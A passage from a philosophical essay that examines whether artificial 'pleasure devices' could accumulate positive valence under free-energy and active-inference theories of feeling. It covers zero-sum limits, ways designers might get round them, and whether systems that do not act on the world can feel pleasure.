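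A device that never returns to its starting point can have a higher total valence, but only up to a limit. If its inputs come from a fixed list of possibilities, such as letters or pixel values, neither surprise nor F can fall below zero, so total valence can't exceed the starting F. A device that starts at 1,000 nats could have about 3,700 times the pleasure of the woman who changed her mind about the rain. Over a year, its average valence would be at most about 0.00003 nats per second.

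F can be negative for continuous inputs, such as a temperature measured to any number of decimal places, so it has no floor. But each further nat of reduction requires the device to shrink its typical error by a factor of about 2.7. Lowering F by one nat per second for 100 seconds would mean predicting the temperature about 10⁴³ times more accurately than at the start, and no sensor could be that precise.

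The same cancellation occurs at each level of a hierarchical model, so the sum of the levels with fixed weights is also zero over a cycle. Total valence is similarly limited under Van de Cruys's rule, where it depends only on how far the expected rate of progress has shifted.

### Ways round the limit

The designers could try to keep the device from feeling the rise by letting F fall from 5 to 1, switching the device off, restoring its original state and switching it on again. Joffily and Coricelli's definition does not mention consciousness, so if the device still compares its new F with the last one, its valence when it restarts is −4. Joffily and Coricelli quote Ben-Ze'ev's remark that "loss of satisfaction does not produce a neutral state, but misery". If the designers also erase the last value, the device has nothing to compare its new F with and begins again with no loss.

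They could also build a thousand devices and run each one once. Each would have a total valence of 4. A hedonistic utilitarian who adds up pleasure wouldn't mind that it belonged to a thousand short-lived devices instead of one lasting device. The limit therefore applies to a single continuous subject, not to the total pleasure a civilisation could make. This greatly weakens it as an objection to hedonium, provided a device could feel anything while its F fell.

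A device could also keep acquiring new things to learn. Joffily and Coricelli calculate F separately for each hidden state, so the F of a newly added state could fall without first having risen. Whether this works depends on whether F is calculated for each state or for the whole model, because the whole model's F would jump when the new state was added.

Another possibility is to weight rises and falls in F unequally. If rises counted half as much as falls, each cycle from 5 to 1 and back would yield 4 − 2 = 2. But losses generally seem to affect people more than equal gains do, and if rises counted double, the same cycle would yield −4. It is more promising to suppose that the strength of a feeling grows less than proportionally with the change in F. If it grew with the square root, the four small falls would still add 4, while the single large rise would subtract only 2. The designers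 should then make falls in F gradual and rises sudden. Joffily and Coricelli's theory doesn't support such a rule, because it equates valence with the rate at which F falls.

The weights could also vary over time, for example on a timer, so that the device attended to a level of its model while F was falling there and ignored that level while F was rising. If the device itself chose where to attend, it would be performing covert actions and would no longer be a passive predictor.

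Mood may be the easiest way to make the device feel good while its F doesn't change. Joffily and Coricelli call mood a lasting valenced level, and it doesn't depend on F. If a high mood feels good, the designers need to set only one constant for the device to feel good indefinitely. This is so easy that it casts doubt on whether the constant is a feeling. Joffily and Coricelli derive valence from F but only interpret the constant as mood, so the doubt does not affect their main definition.

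The forecast theory has no zero-sum limit either. A device could keep predicting rapid progress while making none, as long as it never learned from its mistakes. Fernández Velasco and Loev could say that a brain would correct such a forecast, but the designers of a pleasure device would have no reason to let the device do the same.

### Why Balduzzi's measure can gain on a round trip

Although Balduzzi's definition also involves a rate, his valence need not cancel over a cycle. The log scale, λ, returns to its starting value, but only the part of its change that comes through internal signals is felt. Balduzzi notes that unfelt changes can offset felt ones, so a cycle can still be pleasant overall.

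Suppose a body has two limbs. One always has a responsiveness of 1. The other has a responsiveness of 1 at rest, and pain receptors control its gain. The scale is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two responsiveness values.

| Event | Responsiveness of the second limb | Change in λ | Felt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ache halves the gain while the limb rests | 1 to 0.5 | −0.235 | Yes |
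| Outside events call the limb into use | 0.5 to 1.5 | +0.478 | No |
| The ache lifts | 1.5 to 3 | +0.562 | Yes |
| Outside events let the limb rest again | 3 to 1 | −0.805 | No |

The changes in λ add up to zero, but the felt changes add up to +0.327. The relief is larger than the pain because the ache begins when the limb contributes little to the body's responsiveness and ends when the limb contributes a lot. The body could repeat this any number of times and gain 0.327 each time.

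This trick would not work with hunger in the simpler versions of Balduzzi's model, because the energy signal there scales all responses by the same proportion. It also would not help the frozen device or the passive predictor, because the body must still be a subject that sustains itself and has something that can ache.

### Does affective charge cancel too?

A limit similar to the one on Joffily and Coricelli's valence applies to affective charge, even though affective charge doesn't depend on how F changes overall.

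Each charge is subtracted from β, the inverse of precision. If the agent keeps the resulting β for the next round, the charges add up to the starting β minus the final β. Because β must stay above zero, this total is always less than the starting β.

Suppose the hiker starts with a β of 1 and sets out in the fog every morning. She never remembers which path she took, but she keeps her confidence, and she comes to the cairn every day. Her charge is 0.20 on the first day, as before, and shrinks to 0.13, 0.08 and 0.06 over the next three, because the more she trusts her scores, the surer she is of the ridge before she sees the cairn. After four days β has dropped to 0.53. Her total charge will stay below 1 however many cairns she finds.

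If her confidence returns to its default every night, as it does in the version of the model without the slower level, she gets 0.20 every morning, or about 200 over a thousand mornings. Whether the return is unpleasant depends on what valence is. If valence is the charge, which the agent computes only from evidence, she feels nothing overnight. If it is the change in her confidence, whatever the cause, she loses 0.20 each night and the total is zero again.

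A second obstacle is that the charge averages zero over the evidence an agent expects. The hiker gains every morning only because she meets more cairns than her model implies. If she learned this, she would begin each day almost certain of the ridge, and finding the cairns would hardly change her confidence. To repeat the gain each day, the designers would have to erase what the agent has learned as well as its confidence.

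The slower level is a steadier alternative, because there the agent can go on believing that it is in the good state. The designers could write a model in which the good state never ends. But the agent would then be in that state because the designers had built it into the model, which makes it harder to believe that the state is a feeling.

### From "linked to action" to "cannot feel pleasure"

Hesp and colleagues write that "valence is linked inextricably to action". There are two gaps in the argument that a non-acting generator therefore cannot feel pleasure.

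Hesp and colleagues show how an agent could compute valence from its plans. This rules out valence in a device that does no such computation only if valence is that computation. Solms looks for laws that explain both experience and brain activity, such as the rule that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. But a creature that could hold twenty items would still have short-term memory. Similarly, even if affective charge predicted people's happiness perfectly, that might only show how valence works in humans, and other systems could produce it differently.

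Supporters of the exclusion can reply that identities in science rest on this kind of evidence. Scientists accepted that water is H₂O without first proving that it had to be. If people's feelings followed the charge even when reward, progress and F all predicted different feelings, the simplest conclusion would be that the charge is the feeling. Supporters can add that the good state in the model means roughly that one's plans deserve trust, and that it cannot mean this in a system that has no plans.

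The reply is good, but it depends on results that nobody has yet. So far, the gambling experiments give more support to reward prediction error, and the racing-car experiment gives more support to errors about the chance of winning. A person can make either kind of error without comparing plans. Opponents can also point out that a system's states can count as better or worse without any plans, since a preference and a prediction are enough in Pattisapu and colleagues' model.

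The other gap is that "action" means different things in the theory and in the description of the generator. In the theory, it means choosing among modelled policies, but the generator is non-acting only in the sense that it sends nothing to the world. If the identity holds, it rules out pleasure in the passive predictor and in any frozen device without policies, but not in the closed planner, which chooses all the time, or in the disconnected brain. If "non-acting" also meant making no covert choices, the argument would be valid, but its conclusion would be only that systems without policies feel no pleasure. That conclusion would not apply to a silent, motionless generator whose designers gave it policies to choose between.

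Two routes with different scores and one informative clue are enough for a positive charge, so the hiker example can be calculated in a few spreadsheet cells. If the charge were sufficient for pleasure, recalculating the spreadsheet would produce a little pleasure. Supporters of the theory must either accept this or add a further condition for consciousness. Deane's proposal is one candidate, since he requires confidence that extends from single movements up to the system's general ability to stay alive and well. That condition would exclude the spreadsheet and probably the simple closed planner, but because they have nothing to keep alive rather than because they do not act on the world.

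Dreams are a problem for anyone who defends a broader exclusion by arguing that choices in a sealed simulation don't count because nothing real depends on them. A dreamer's muscles are largely paralysed and her surroundings are imaginary, yet she chooses which way to run and can be terrified or delighted. Solms and Balduzzi can answer that her brain still regulates her living body while she sleeps. But that answer gives up the claim that pleasure requires an effect on the outside world, so the only remaining reason to deny that the closed planner has valence is that it has nothing to sustain.
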